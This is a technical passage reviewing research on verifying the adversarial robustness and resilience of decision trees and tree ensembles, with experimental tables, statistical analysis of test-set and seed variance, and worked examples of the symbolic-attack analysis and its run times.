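Calzavara and colleagues also looked for the problem in real data. They used four datasets, scaled every feature to between 0 and 1, and set aside 20% of each dataset for testing. For each dataset they trained two ensembles of seven trees, each three levels deep, which vote on the label. They trained one ensemble with a standard algorithm and the other with TREANT, which trains trees to withstand attacks. The attacker could change one feature of an input by up to δ, which was 0.03 for diabetes, 0.07 for cod-rna (a dataset on RNA sequences), 0.15 for breast cancer and 0.20 for sensorless (two classes from a larger dataset with 48 features). An exact verifier computed r, so weak attacks and failed proofs did not affect the results.

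They then made 100 synthetic test sets from each original by replacing every input with a random neighbour. They kept the old labels and considered only sets on which accuracy stayed roughly the same, but they don't say how much it could change. The table shows the results at the largest ε they tried for each dataset. The standard errors in the last column come from the formula above.

| Dataset (test inputs, ε) | Training | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, synthetic sets | r, original | r, synthetic sets | Standard error of r |
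|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (154, 0.04) | standard | 0.714 | 0.688–0.727 | 0.649 | 0.630–0.701 | 0.038 |
| | robust | 0.727 | 0.708–0.747 | 0.714 | 0.675–0.734 | 0.036 |
| Cod-rna (11,907, 0.04) | standard | 0.775 | 0.768–0.775 | 0.686 | 0.650–0.686 | 0.004 |
| | robust | 0.750 | 0.752–0.761 | 0.714 | 0.703–0.723 | 0.004 |
| Breast cancer (137, 0.08) | standard | 0.948 | 0.933–0.970 | 0.926 | 0.904–0.963 | 0.022 |
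| | robust | 0.970 | 0.926–0.956 | 0.956 | 0.904–0.956 | 0.018 |
| Sensorless (2,128, 0.06) | standard | 1.000 | 1.000–1.000 | 0.985 | 0.975–0.989 | 0.003 |
| | robust | 1.000 | 0.990–1.000 | 0.999 | 0.962–0.999 | 0.001 |

Across test sets, robustness varied by up to about 0.07 and accuracy by up to about 0.04. The variation generally grew with ε. For the standard cod-rna ensemble, the worst score fell from 0.676 at ε = 0.01 to 0.665, 0.657 and 0.650 as ε increased. Calzavara and colleagues conclude that robustness is generally more sensitive than accuracy to small amounts of noise, and that a lucky test set can give a false sense of security even for robustly trained models. They tried only 100 sets, so the true gap may be wider.

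This explanation isn't necessary for the two small datasets. The standard diabetes ensemble was robust at 100 of 154 inputs, and the 95% interval for that score, 0.57 to 0.72, covers the entire range of scores on the synthetic sets. Scores varied much less across the synthetic sets than they would across newly drawn ones. The best and worst scores from 100 independent samples typically lie about five standard errors apart, which for diabetes is 0.19, nearly three times the observed 0.07. The synthetic sets contain slightly altered versions of the same 154 patients rather than different patients, so the experiment leaves out most of the chance variation from drawing a small test set. The breast cancer results fit the same pattern.

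Sampling error also limits what the diabetes data show about training. TREANT raised r from 0.649 to 0.714, which is ten more robust inputs out of 154. If each score came from its own test set, the difference would be only 1.2 standard errors. But both ensembles were tested on the same inputs, so much of the sampling error cancels, and Bowyer and colleagues describe how to compute the standard error from the paired differences. The improvement is 3.3 standard errors if TREANT gained ten robust inputs and lost none, but 1.4 if it gained 30 and lost 20. The two scores alone are not enough to tell which case is closer to the truth.

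Cod-rna is harder to put down to sampling error. Its worst synthetic set scored 0.036 below the original, or more than eight standard errors.

### Why the noise lowers the score

Mu and Lim show that adding random noise to inputs amounts to sampling from a different distribution, a blurred version of the original. The score on a synthetic set made this way is therefore an unbiased estimate of robustness under the blurred distribution. That may differ from population robustness, and adding more inputs to the set would not remove the difference.

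Blurring lowers r when inputs are scarce near the classifier's boundary and more common further away, a pattern we would expect if training has separated the classes well. Suppose 100 correctly labelled inputs lie in a thin strip just inside the zone that attacks can reach, and 300 lie in an equally thin strip just outside it. If noise moves a quarter of each group across the edge, 75 robust inputs become unstable and only 25 unstable ones become robust, so r falls even though the classifier and the attacker have not changed. If the inputs were spread evenly, equal numbers would cross in each direction and r would stay the same.

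The same mechanism could explain why r changed more than accuracy. An input's contribution to accuracy changes only when the input crosses the boundary, where there may be few inputs, while its contribution to r changes when it crosses the edge of the attackable zone, which lies up to δ further into the data.

The cod-rna scores allow a rough check on whether the drop came from blurring or from an unlucky draw of the noise. Calzavara and colleagues drew the noise at random for each input. If those draws are independent, the scores of the synthetic sets have a standard deviation of at most √(r(1 − r)/n), about 0.004. The lowest of 100 scores usually lies about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, so a minimum of 0.650 puts the mean at about 0.66 or lower, compared with 0.686 on the original test set. Most of the drop was therefore probably common to all the synthetic sets.

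The maximum scores support this reading. At every ε of 0.02 or above, the highest reported score is exactly 0.686, the same as the original test set's score. A synthetic set with that score would be about six standard deviations above the mean, so the maximum may well come from the original test set, counted among the candidates. For the robust sensorless ensemble, the maximum also equals the original score, 0.999, at every ε.

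Blurring does not always lower the score. For the robust cod-rna ensemble, some synthetic scores were above the original 0.714 and others below it, and accuracy was slightly higher on the synthetic sets than on real data. The two ensembles evidently differ in where the inputs lie relative to the boundary.

The accuracy filter also does not make the synthetic sets equivalent to fresh draws. It checks how many inputs crossed the decision boundary, but r depends on how many moved close to it. The standard sensorless ensemble kept an accuracy of 1.000 in every reported case while r dropped as low as 0.975.

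A more direct experiment would use fresh inputs. The cod-rna test set could be split into 77 separate sets of 154 inputs, the size of the diabetes test set, and the variation in their scores would show how much a score on a set that small depends on chance. Where labelled data are scarce, new inputs can be drawn from a generative model instead, as in *GREAT Score* (2023). The paper proves how many draws are enough to bring the average of its own robustness measure close to the true mean. Its bound is cautious, and requires about 128,000 draws for a tolerance of 0.05 at 95% confidence. Unlike noisy copies, these inputs are independent draws, but the result describes the generator's distribution and is only as relevant as the generator is realistic.

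Calzavara and colleagues anticipate the objection that every empirical score depends on its test set. They reply that this isn't necessarily a problem, since evaluating a classifier always takes a good test set, and that only excessive dependence gives false security. The experiment does not show dependence beyond ordinary sampling error for diabetes and breast cancer, but for cod-rna and the robust sensorless ensemble it shows that a small systematic change in the inputs can lower robustness by about 0.03. This is a weakness if deployed inputs will be noisier than the test data, for instance because the customer's sensors are worse.

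Resilience addresses this second problem because it requires stability at every input that the noise could produce, but it does not reduce sampling error. R is also a share of test inputs, so its standard error is √(R(1 − R)/n), which is 0.15 in the constructed example, where R is 0.4 and n is 10. Two independent test sets of ten could easily give different values of R.

### Luck in training

A neural network's robustness score also depends on chance in training. Training starts from random numbers set by a seed, and a different seed produces a different network from the same data and settings. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much certified robustness varies with the seed alone. They trained ten small networks with different seeds on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and another ten on NASA images of Mars,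 where the task is to detect frost. Training stopped once test accuracy reached 99.4% for the digits and 84% for the frost images. They then gave a leading verifier five minutes per input to prove each network stable at the first 100 test inputs.

| Dataset | Attack radius δ | Mean certified share | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
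| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The accuracy of the ten MNIST networks had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points.

Chance in drawing the test set cannot explain the MNIST result. If ten networks were equally robust and their failures were independent across inputs, their scores on 100 inputs would have a standard deviation of at most 5 points. Le and Cao also split the 100 inputs in half and checked whether networks that did well on one half did well on the other. For MNIST the correlation was at least 96.6% at every radius, so some seeds did produce networks that were easier to certify.

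For the frost images, the spread was between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five of the six radii tested, barely more than chance could produce with 100 inputs. The correlation between halves ranged from 31.1% to 83.4%. Le and Cao take this as a warning that a seed that scores well by luck may not do so on new data. The correlations are uncertain, though, because they come from only ten networks. The 95% interval around 31.1% is roughly −40% to 79%.

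Le and Cao took the split from Jordan (2023), who applied it to accuracy on CIFAR-10 in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*. Among 60,000 networks given full-length training, the quarter that scored best on one half of the test set were only 0.02 percentage points more accurate than average on the other half. Jordan estimates that the variance in true accuracy was about a twentieth of the variance measured on the test set. Differences in accuracy between seeds therefore mostly reflect how well each network happens to match a particular test set. If a developer trains many networks and reports the best test score, that score is no longer an unbiased estimate, because the choice favours networks whose test scores exceed their true accuracy.

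The wide spread on MNIST partly reflects the choice of radius. Le and Cao tested at a radius where the average score falls steeply, by about 30 points for every 0.001 added to δ. A standard deviation of 28.9 points is therefore about what one would see if the networks differed by 0.001, or roughly 14%, in how large an attack they can withstand. The same networks would score much more alike at a radius where nearly every input is safe, or nearly none is. The scores are also lower bounds, so some of the spread may come from some networks being harder to verify rather than easier to attack.

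Networks trained on attacked examples seem to vary much less in their accuracy under attack. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) reports a robust accuracy of 48.12% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.35 points over three seeds. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), where the attacker may change only a few pixels, reports standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.7 points over three runs. Three runs are too few to measure a spread well, but a spread of 20 points would probably still be visible.

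In a CIFAR-10 robustness score of 48.12% ± 0.35, the ±0.35 covers only variation between training seeds. On the full test set of 10,000 images, the score also has a sampling error of 0.5 points. A customer buying one trained detector needs only the sampling error, since the seed is already fixed. A researcher claiming that a new training method improves robustness needs both errors, because another seed might have reversed the comparison.

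Le and Cao surveyed 11 papers that report gains in certified robustness, and none gave a confidence interval. The largest gain in each paper was between 2.04 and 9.85 percentage points, less than the largest standard deviation on either of Le and Cao's datasets. This comparison is suggestive at best, because they trained their networks without a defence and looked at the radii where scores change fastest. The gains could be much larger than the seed variation of the methods that produced them, but readers would need results from repeated runs to tell.

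## Computing resilience for decision trees and tree ensembles

An ordinary robustness verifier checks one input at a time, but resilience requires stability at every input in N(x). Even a small neighbourhood contains infinitely many inputs, so checking each one is impossible. Calzavara and colleagues instead start by analysing the classifier, without a test set, to find the part of the input space where it is stable. To test resilience at x, they then check whether N(x) lies entirely inside that part.

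### The stable region and two lower bounds

Let S be the set of inputs at which the classifier g is stable. By definition, g is resilient at x exactly when it is robust at x and N(x) lies inside S. Computing S is too slow for most tree ensembles, so the analysis finds a smaller set S′ inside it. The classifier is stable at every input in S′ and may also be stable at some inputs outside it.

This gives a certified lower bound for each score:

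r̂ = (number of test inputs that g labels correctly and that lie in S′) / (number of test inputs)

R̂ = (number of test inputs at which g is robust and whose whole neighbourhood lies in S′) / (number of test inputs)

Calzavara and colleagues suggest using any existing verifier to establish the robustness that R̂ requires. With their definitions, no such verifier is necessary. Since x belongs to N(x), g is stable at x whenever N(x) lies in S′, and only the label remains to be checked. Every input that counts towards R̂ therefore also counts towards r̂, so

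R̂ ≤ r̂ ≤ r and R̂ ≤ R ≤ r.

Calzavara and colleagues do not know the true R in their experiments, so they judge the quality of S′ by how close r̂ comes to the exact r. This measure is imperfect because R̂ can be further below R than r̂ is below r. A false alarm (a stable input that the analysis fails to prove stable) anywhere in N(x) removes x from R̂, but only a false alarm at x itself removes x from r̂.

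The answer to the simpler question of whether g is stable everywhere is nearly always no. Inputs next to a threshold that separates two labels are unstable whenever an attacker can push them across it. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) makes the same point about strict guarantees over the whole input space, which inevitably have counterexamples once a decision boundary depends on a continuous feature.

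### The attacker's costs and budget

The analysis needs a description of A(x) that holds for every x. Calzavara and colleagues give each feature a whole-number cost and a change interval, which is the range of amounts the attacker can add to it. For each input, the attacker can change any set of features whose total cost is within a budget, adding any amount from its interval to each.

Suppose a spammer can add up to 50 posts to an account at a cost of 1, and up to 1,000 followers at a cost of 2. The spammer can make either change with a budget of 2, but needs a budget of 3 to make both.

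Several common attackers fit this model:

| Attacker | Change interval of each feature | Cost of each feature | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes at most k features, by any amount (L0) | −∞ to +∞ | 1 | k |
| Changes every feature by up to δ (L∞) | −δ to +δ | 1 | number of features |
| Changes one feature by up to δ | −δ to +δ | 1 | 1 |

Changing a feature has a fixed cost, whatever the size of the change within the allowed range. The model therefore cannot express a limit on the combined size of all changes, such as the L1 limit of 0.75 in the example with two similar test sets. An evaluator can still get a lower bound by analysing a stronger attacker that the model covers, in this case one who can change both features by up to 0.75 each. The bound is valid because a classifier that is stable against the stronger attacker is also stable against the weaker one.

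### One tree

A decision tree only compares features with thresholds, so changing an input has no effect unless it moves a feature's value across a threshold. The analysis uses a limited number of symbolic attacks to describe all the changes that do this. A symbolic attack consists of a box of original inputs, a box of altered inputs the attacker may produce from them, and a cost. A box is a range of values for each feature.

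The analysis starts at the root of the tree with a single symbolic attack of cost 0, in which both boxes are the whole input space. It then passes symbolic attacks down the tree. At a node that sends inputs with feature f at most v to the left, each symbolic attack can produce two new ones for the left branch:

- **No new change.** Some of the altered inputs are already on the left. The analysis trims the box of altered inputs to values of f up to v. If the attacker has not changed f so far, it trims the box of originals in the same way. If the attacker has changed f, it keeps the originals from which the left side is within reach. The cost stays the same.
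- **A new change.** If the attacker has not changed f yet, can lower it, and can afford to, the analysis adds a symbolic attack that takes originals just above v to values just below it. The cost rises by the cost of f.

The right branch works the same way in the other direction.

Once every leaf has its symbolic attacks, the analysis compares leaves with different labels. It takes the box of original inputs that reach one leaf at cost 0 and the box of original inputs that an attacker can send to the other leaf at a positive cost. If the boxes overlap, the inputs in the overlap have one label when unaltered and may get another under attack. The analysis adds the overlap to a list of unstable boxes, and S′ is everything outside the list.

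Calzavara and colleagues demonstrate this on the earlier two-feature tree. The tree splits at x1 = 10, then at x2 = 5 on the left and x2 = 8 on the right, and predicts +1 for low x2 and −1 for high x2. This time the attacker can change one feature by up to 1.

At the first split, the left branch receives the inputs with x1 ≤ 10 at cost 0. It also receives, at cost 1, the inputs with x1 between 10 and 11 that the attacker has lowered to between 9 and 10. Those inputs have used up the budget, so the attacker cannot also push them across x2 = 5. The four leaves end up with these originals:

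| Leaf | Label | Originals at cost 0 | Originals at cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower left | +1 | x1 ≤ 10, x2 ≤ 5 | x1 ≤ 10, 5 < x2 ≤ 6; and 10 < x1 ≤ 11, x2 ≤ 5 |
| Upper left | −1 | x1 ≤ 10, x2 > 5 | x1 ≤ 10, 4 < x2 ≤ 5; and 10 < x1 ≤ 11, x2 > 5 |
| Lower right | +1 | x1 > 10, x2 ≤ 8 | x1 > 10, 8 < x2 ≤ 9; and 9 < x1 ≤ 10, x2 ≤ 8 |
| Upper right | −1 | x1 > 10, x2 > 8 | x1 > 10, 7 < x2 ≤ 8; and 9 < x1 ≤ 10, x2 > 8 |

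Inputs with x1 ≤ 10 and x2 ≤ 5 reach the lower left leaf without any change. By raising x2, the attacker can send those with x2 > 4 to the upper left leaf instead. The two leaves therefore overlap where x1 ≤ 10 and 4 < x2 ≤ 5, and the tree is unstable there. An input with x2 = 4 is safe because raising it by 1 gives 5, which still satisfies x2 ≤ 5.

Going through all the pairs gives six unstable boxes:

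| Unstable originals | Attack | Change of label |
|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 10, 4 < x2 ≤ 5 | raise x2 | +1 to −1 |
| x1 ≤ 10, 5 < x2 ≤ 6 | lower x2 | −1 to +1 |
| 9 < x1 ≤ 10, 5 < x2 ≤ 8 | raise x1 | −1 to +1 |
| x1 > 10, 7 < x2 ≤ 8 | raise x2 | +1 to −1 |
| x1 > 10, 8 < x2 ≤ 9 | lower x2 | −1 to +1 |
| 10 < x1 ≤ 11, 5 < x2 ≤ 8 | lower x1 | +1 to −1 |

Crossing x1 = 10 changes the output only when x2 is between 5 and 8. Below 5 both sides output +1, and above 8 both output −1. With a budget of 2 the attacker could change both features, and two more squares would become unstable. In the square where 9 < x1 ≤ 10 and 8 < x2 ≤ 9, raising x1 and lowering x2 changes the output from −1 to +1. In the square where 10 < x1 ≤ 11 and 4 < x2 ≤ 5, lowering x1 and raising x2 changes it from +1 to −1.

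Given the list of unstable boxes, resilience is easy to test. If N(x) is a box, it lies in S′ when it overlaps none of the unstable boxes, and two boxes overlap only if their ranges overlap in every feature. Suppose the neighbours of x differ from it by at most 0.5 in each feature. The tree labels the input (12, 7) as +1 and is stable there, because raising x2 by 1 gives exactly 8. But the neighbourhood of (12, 7) extends up to x2 = 7.5 and overlaps the unstable box with x2 between 7 and 8, so the tree is not resilient there. The neighbourhood of (12, 6) extends only up to x2 = 6.5 and down to x1 = 11.5. It overlaps no unstable box, so the tree is resilient there if +1 is the correct label.

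Calzavara and colleagues prove that this analysis is sound, meaning that every unstable input lies in some box on the list. They conjecture that it is also complete for single trees, meaning that every box on the list contains at least one real attack. In their experiments on single trees, r̂ always equalled the exact r.

### Several trees

Computing resilience is much harder for ensembles than for single trees. Each tree divides the input space into boxes, one per leaf, and the ensemble's label depends on which combination of leaves an input reaches. Nine trees with eight leaves each have 134 million combinations, and 17 have about 2 quadrillion. Most combinations are empty because their boxes do not all overlap. The 17 trees have at most 119 distinct splits, which divide the space into about 4 billion cells if they are spread evenly over eight features.

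Verifying the robustness of a tree ensemble at a single input is NP-complete, a result that *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2019) cites from earlier work. No known algorithm therefore avoids exponential time in the worst case. According to *Efficient and Principled Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (Cazzaro, 2024), finding the whole stable region is at least as hard, because the region would show whether any given input is stable.

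Calzavara and colleagues therefore use an approximation that runs the single-tree analysis on each tree and pools the results into a list of candidate attacks. This list covers every attack on the ensemble, because the majority vote cannot change unless at least one tree changes its label. Many candidates are harmless, though, because the other trees can outvote the one that changes.

For each candidate, the algorithm works out which labels the ensemble might give in the box of originals and in the box of altered inputs. If more than half the trees give the same label throughout a box, that is the ensemble's label there. Otherwise the algorithm treats every label as possible. It then does one of three things:

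- **Drop.** If both boxes have the same single label, the attack cannot change the ensemble's label, and the candidate goes.
- **Keep.** If the two boxes have no possible label in common, the candidate goes on the final list of unstable boxes.
- **Split.** In all other cases, the algorithm cuts the box of originals into smaller boxes and examines each one later.

In this example, three trees have one split each. Tree A outputs −1 if x1 ≤ 10 and +1 otherwise. Tree B outputs +1 if x1 ≤ 12 and −1 otherwise. Tree C outputs +1 if x2 ≤ 5 and −1 otherwise. The attacker can change only x2, by up to 2.

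Only tree C can change its label. One candidate raises x2 from between 3 and 5 to between 5 and 7, with x1 unrestricted. A and B could each give either label, so the majority is uncertain in both boxes, and the algorithm splits the candidate into three pieces at x1 = 10 and x1 = 12. For x1 up to 10, A and B give different labels, so C determines the majority. The majority label changes from +1 to −1, so the algorithm keeps the piece. Between 10 and 12, A and B both output +1, which is already a majority, so the algorithm drops the piece. Above 12, A and B again give different labels, and the algorithm keeps the piece.

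### Soundness, false alarms and early stopping

Calzavara and colleagues prove a soundness theorem for ensembles. If an attacker can turn an input x into a version z with a different ensemble label, then some symbolic attack on the final list has x among its originals and z among its altered inputs. They show that no step can lose such a pair. The pooled list contains every pair at the start. Keeping a candidate removes nothing, dropping one is safe because all its inputs have the same label, and splitting one is safe as long as every pair ends up in one of the pieces.

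Soundness therefore does not depend on how long the algorithm runs. If the evaluator stops it early, the unresolved candidates count as unstable. Some of them may be false alarms, so r̂ and R̂ can be too low but never too high. More rounds can only shrink the region on the list, so both bounds rise or stay the same.

Running the algorithm for longer does not remove every false alarm. Suppose the attacker on the three trees can now change either x1 or x2 by up to 2, but not both. At (11, 4), all three trees output +1. The ensemble is stable there because changing x2 can flip only tree C, and changing x1 can flip tree A or tree B but not both.

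The published algorithm cannot prove this, because its box of altered inputs does not record which feature the attacker changed. For originals with x1 between 10 and 12, the candidate that raises x2 also allows x1 to be anywhere from 8 to 14, so the algorithm cannot rule out that both A and B output −1. Splitting the originals more finely does not help, since even the single value x1 = 11 can move to 9 or to 13. The published results for the two-feature tree show the same imprecision. One attack there uses the whole budget on x1, yet its box of altered inputs includes values of x2 as low as 4 for originals with x2 above 5.

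A more precise algorithm could remove this kind of false alarm, but a complete one would have to solve an NP-hard problem. Calzavara and colleagues think a complete analysis may be feasible for particular attackers and leave that to future work.

### Run times

Analyzing a single tree took less than a second at every depth from 3 to 15. Calzavara and colleagues timed ensembles of depth-3 trees on the diabetes dataset, which has eight features, using 20 threads. An ensemble of nine trees took seconds, and one of 17 trees took about 16 minutes.

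The attacker's budget affected the computation time less than the number of trees did. Raising the budget from 1 to 5 on an ensemble of 11 trees increased the time from about 12 to about 40 seconds. If 11 trees take 12 seconds and 17 take 16 minutes, the time roughly doubles with each extra tree, and 25 trees would take about three days. This estimate is crude, partly because the 11-tree ensemble was trained against a stronger attacker.

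Early stopping makes larger ensembles more practical. For the 17 trees, r̂ and R̂ rose steeply over the first 120 rounds and then levelled off. The program splits at most 5% of the candidates in each round. To get useful bounds early, it starts with the candidates it has split least often and, among those, the ones with the fewest undecided trees.

The number of features is a more serious obstacle. Calzavara and colleagues report preliminary experiments on MNIST, whose images have 784 features, which suggest that the method may not scale to such data. The analysis has to cover the whole input space, including vast regions that contain no images of digits.

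### An ordinary verifier at a larger radius

When the attacker can move between neighbours in small steps, an ordinary robustness verifier can prove resilience. It only has to check that every input in B(x), the set of inputs the attacker can produce from any neighbour of x, has the correct label. This is an exception to Calzavara and colleagues' statement that ordinary verifiers cannot prove resilience without an analysis like theirs.

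If A(x) and N(x) are both L∞ balls, B(x) is a single box. For an attacker who changes only one feature, B(x) consists of one box per feature, in which that feature can vary by δ + ε and the others by ε. For the two-feature tree, with δ = 1 and ε = 0.5, one of the boxes for the input (12, 7) has x2 from 5.5 to 8.5. The tree outputs −1 when x2 is above 8, so it is not resilient at (12, 7), which agrees with the earlier result.

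The verifier of Chen and colleagues accepts any box. It first discards every leaf that the box does not touch, so checking one input takes much less computation than mapping the whole space. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) describes the next step as a graph with one point for each remaining leaf and a line between any two whose boxes overlap. If every pair of boxes in a set overlaps, all the boxes share a common region. An input can therefore reach a combination of leaves, one from each tree, exactly when a line connects every pair of them. The verifier looks for a combination whose total score gives the wrong label.

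Checking every combination takes exponential time. Chen and colleagues instead merge the trees in small groups, find the worst score in each group and add these scores. The true worst case cannot exceed this total, so if the total still gives the correct label, no allowed attack can change the label. Merging more trees tightens the bound until it is exact, and the user can stop at any stage.

On a boosted ensemble for the diabetes data, this method took 0.018 seconds per input, including a ten-step search for the largest radius it could prove. That radius averaged 0.042, compared with an exact value of 0.049. On MNIST, it took about 5 seconds per input for an ordinary ensemble and 13 seconds for a robustly trained one, while an exact method took about 6 and 10 minutes. The loss of precision was larger on some other datasets, such as web spam, where the provable radius was about two thirds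 of the exact one.

From these figures, the ordinary verifier looks faster than the one-off analysis for a test set of typical size. One query on the diabetes data takes about 0.002 seconds, and testing resilience against an attacker who changes one feature requires eight queries per input, so the 154 test inputs would take a few seconds. The ordinary verifier could test more than 60,000 inputs in the 16 minutes that the one-off analysis spent on 17 trees. This comparison is rough because the ensembles and machines were different, and the break-even point could easily be several times higher or lower.

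On MNIST, checking resilience against an attacker who changes one pixel takes up to 784 queries per image, or several minutes. An evaluator can save most of that time by first testing one box in which every pixel varies by δ + ε. This box contains the boxes tested by all the separate queries, so if the ensemble passes, it is resilient at that image. The evaluator then needs to run the separate queries only for images that fail.

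Ordinary verification can also be slow. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports that verification time grows exponentially with model size. Verifying its test sets took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mainly on the dataset, and random forests took about ten times as long as boosted trees.

### Ensembles built for fast verification

Developers can avoid much of this computation by training ensembles that are easy to verify. In 2023, Calzavara and colleagues proposed large-spread ensembles, in which thresholds on the same feature in different trees are always more than twice the attack radius apart. An attacker limited to that radius can then cross a feature's thresholds in only one tree. This rules out conflicts like the one between trees A and B, where the attacker had to lower x1 to flip one tree and raise it to flip the other.

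Without such conflicts, a verifier can analyse each tree separately and combine the results. With majority voting and an L∞ attacker, it only has to count the trees that the attacker can flip, and the ensemble is stable if they are not a majority. For other norms, the verifier adds up the sizes of the smallest attacks that would flip a majority of the trees and checks whether the total is within the radius. Apart from a fast sorting step, the running time grows linearly with the size of the ensemble.

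To build such an ensemble, the training program creates more trees than it needs, picks those whose thresholds conflict least, and shifts the thresholds that are still too close. With 101 trees of depth 6, the verifier checked the whole test set of MNIST images of the digits 2 and 6 in 129 seconds. A leading verifier for ordinary ensembles took 14,448 seconds on a random forest of the same size and failed on 190 images. With ten minutes per image, it still left 166 undecided.

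The restriction often lowers accuracy. With 101 trees, accuracy stayed at 99% on the digits but fell from 98% to 88–89% on a malware dataset. On web spam, it fell from 94% to 91% at the smallest radius and to 85% at the largest.

Fast, exact resilience tests require thresholds that differ by more than 2(δ + ε), so the developer has to choose the combined radius δ + ε before training. If the thresholds are only just far enough apart for δ, the tests cannot also cover a neighbourhood. An ensemble built for a radius of 0.015 supports these tests for any δ and ε that add up to 0.015 or less. The 101-tree digit ensemble was built for that radius and has a robustness score of 0.94 at that radius. By the larger-radius result, its resilience score at δ = 0.005 and ε = 0.01 is also 0.94, with no further computation.

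*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to boosted ensembles, which add up a score from each tree instead of counting votes. Against an L∞ attacker, the verifier finds the reachable leaf in each tree that pushes the total furthest towards the wrong label, then adds up these worst cases, all in linear time. For other norms the problem remains NP-hard, because the attacker has to choose between small changes with little effect and larger ones with more. The verifier handles those cases with a packing algorithm that selects changes within the attacker's limit, which was fast in the experiments.

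Boosting also recovers most of the lost accuracy. On web spam, boosted large-spread ensembles were 97% to 98% accurate at the same three radii. In a separate test with 500 clothing images, the new verifier took 4 seconds and the older one took 3,448. On the digits, however, the older verifier was as fast or faster for L∞ attacks.

Large-spread ensembles suit a developer who can choose the model. They do not help someone who has to evaluate an existing one.

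### Where the one-off analysis is still better

The larger-radius test can be too strict when the attacker cannot change some features, as with the tree that labels accounts by age. A verifier that checks all of B(x) for a single label would reject the account aged 10.2 years, although the tree is resilient there. The stable region gives the right answer because it requires only that each neighbour keep its own label. In these cases an ordinary verifier still gives a valid lower bound on R, though it may be a poor one.

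Once the one-off analysis has found S′, an evaluator can also test new inputs or a different ε by comparing boxes, but a new δ requires a new analysis. An ordinary verifier that finds the distance to the nearest wrong label needs another search for each new input. However, when A(x) and N(x) are balls in the same norm, that one distance gives R for every combination of δ and ε.

The list of unstable boxes also shows developers where an ensemble is weak. Calzavara and colleagues suggest training additional trees to stabilise those regions. Or developers can have the ensemble return no answer there. Cazzaro describes testing fairness with the same analysis by treating sex or race as a feature that the "attacker" can change. The stable region then gives readable conditions, on features such as an applicant's age and job, under which sex or race cannot affect the decision.

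In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) analyse larger ensembles, of 10 to 100 trees with depths of 3 to 6, without using a test set. Their program divides the input space into cells at every threshold in the ensemble, then counts the cells from which a change to chosen features can shift the ensemble's output by more than a set amount. The count is approximate, with a guaranteed margin of error at a chosen confidence level. It cannot replace S′ in calculating R̂, because it does not show whether a particular neighbourhood overlaps any sensitive cells. It also gives every cell equal weight, even if real inputs never fall there.

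## How far resilience falls below robustness in practice

Calzavara and colleagues compared robustness and resilience on 48 models. For each of their four datasets, they trained single trees of depth 3, 5 and 7, and ensembles of 5, 7 and 9 trees of depth 3. They trained each configuration once with a standard algorithm and once with TREANT. The attacker could again change one feature by up to δ, with the same radii as in the experiment on synthetic test sets. The neighbourhood radius ε was between a seventh and a third of δ.

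An exact verifier computed the robustness r, but the analysis of resilience gave only a lower bound, R̂. If R̂ is well below r, the classifier may really be vulnerable close to its test inputs, or the analysis may have raised false alarms.

### Failures at actual neighbours

To tell these apart, Calzavara and colleagues computed worst-neighbour robustness. They drew 100 random neighbours of each test input, as for the synthetic test sets, and checked each one with the exact verifier. They counted an input as lost if the classifier failed at even one neighbour. Every lost input therefore has a specific neighbour that the classifier mislabels or whose predicted label an attacker can change.

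Worst-neighbour robustness is also an upper bound on R. Because the attacker in these experiments can get from x to any neighbour in small steps, an input at which the classifier is resilient can never be lost. Therefore

R̂ ≤ R ≤ worst-neighbour robustness.

The table shows two of the six model sizes. The ensembles have seven trees.

| Dataset (ε) | Model | Training | Accuracy | r | r̂ | Worst-neighbour robustness | R̂ |
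|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (0.01) | depth-5 tree | standard | 0.721 | 0.636 | 0.636 | 0.617 | 0.617 |
| | | TREANT | 0.675 | 0.636 | 0.636 | 0.630 | 0.630 |
| | ensemble | standard | 0.714 | 0.649 | 0.630 | 0.636 | 0.623 |
| | | TREANT | 0.727 | 0.714 | 0.708 | 0.675 | 0.662 |
| Cod-rna (0.01) | depth-5 tree | standard | 0.874 | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.334 | 0.330 |
| | | TREANT | 0.810 | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.643 | 0.641 |
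| | ensemble | standard | 0.775 | 0.686 | 0.666 | 0.640 | 0.612 |
| | | TREANT | 0.750 | 0.714 | 0.713 | 0.698 | 0.697 |
| Breast cancer (0.05) | depth-5 tree | standard | 0.956 | 0.911 | 0.911 | 0.874 | 0.874 |
| | | TREANT | 0.956 | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.793 | 0.793 |
| | ensemble | standard | 0.948 | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.881 |
| | | TREANT | 0.970 | 0.956 | 0.941 | 0.889 | 0.874 |
| Sensorless (0.03) | depth-5 tree | standard | 1.000 | 0.933 | 0.933 | 0.401 | 0.399 |
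| | | TREANT | 1.000 | 0.501 | 0.501 | 0.501 | 0.501 |
| | ensemble | standard | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.977 | 0.935 | 0.912 |
| | | TREANT | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.993 |

Calzavara and colleagues describe gaps of around 0.06 between r and R̂ as common. The median gap across all 48 models is 0.052. The gap reaches 0.10 in seven models, all single trees.

For single trees, R̂ and worst-neighbour robustness differ by at most 0.004, so R is known almost exactly, and nearly all of the gap between r and R̂ reflects a real difference between robustness and resilience. For ensembles, R̂ and worst-neighbour robustness differ by up to 0.045. Most of the gap is still real in most ensembles, but the standard breast cancer ensemble is an exception. Its R̂ is 0.045 below r, and checking random neighbours ruled out none of its robust inputs, so R could be anywhere from 0.881 to 0.926.

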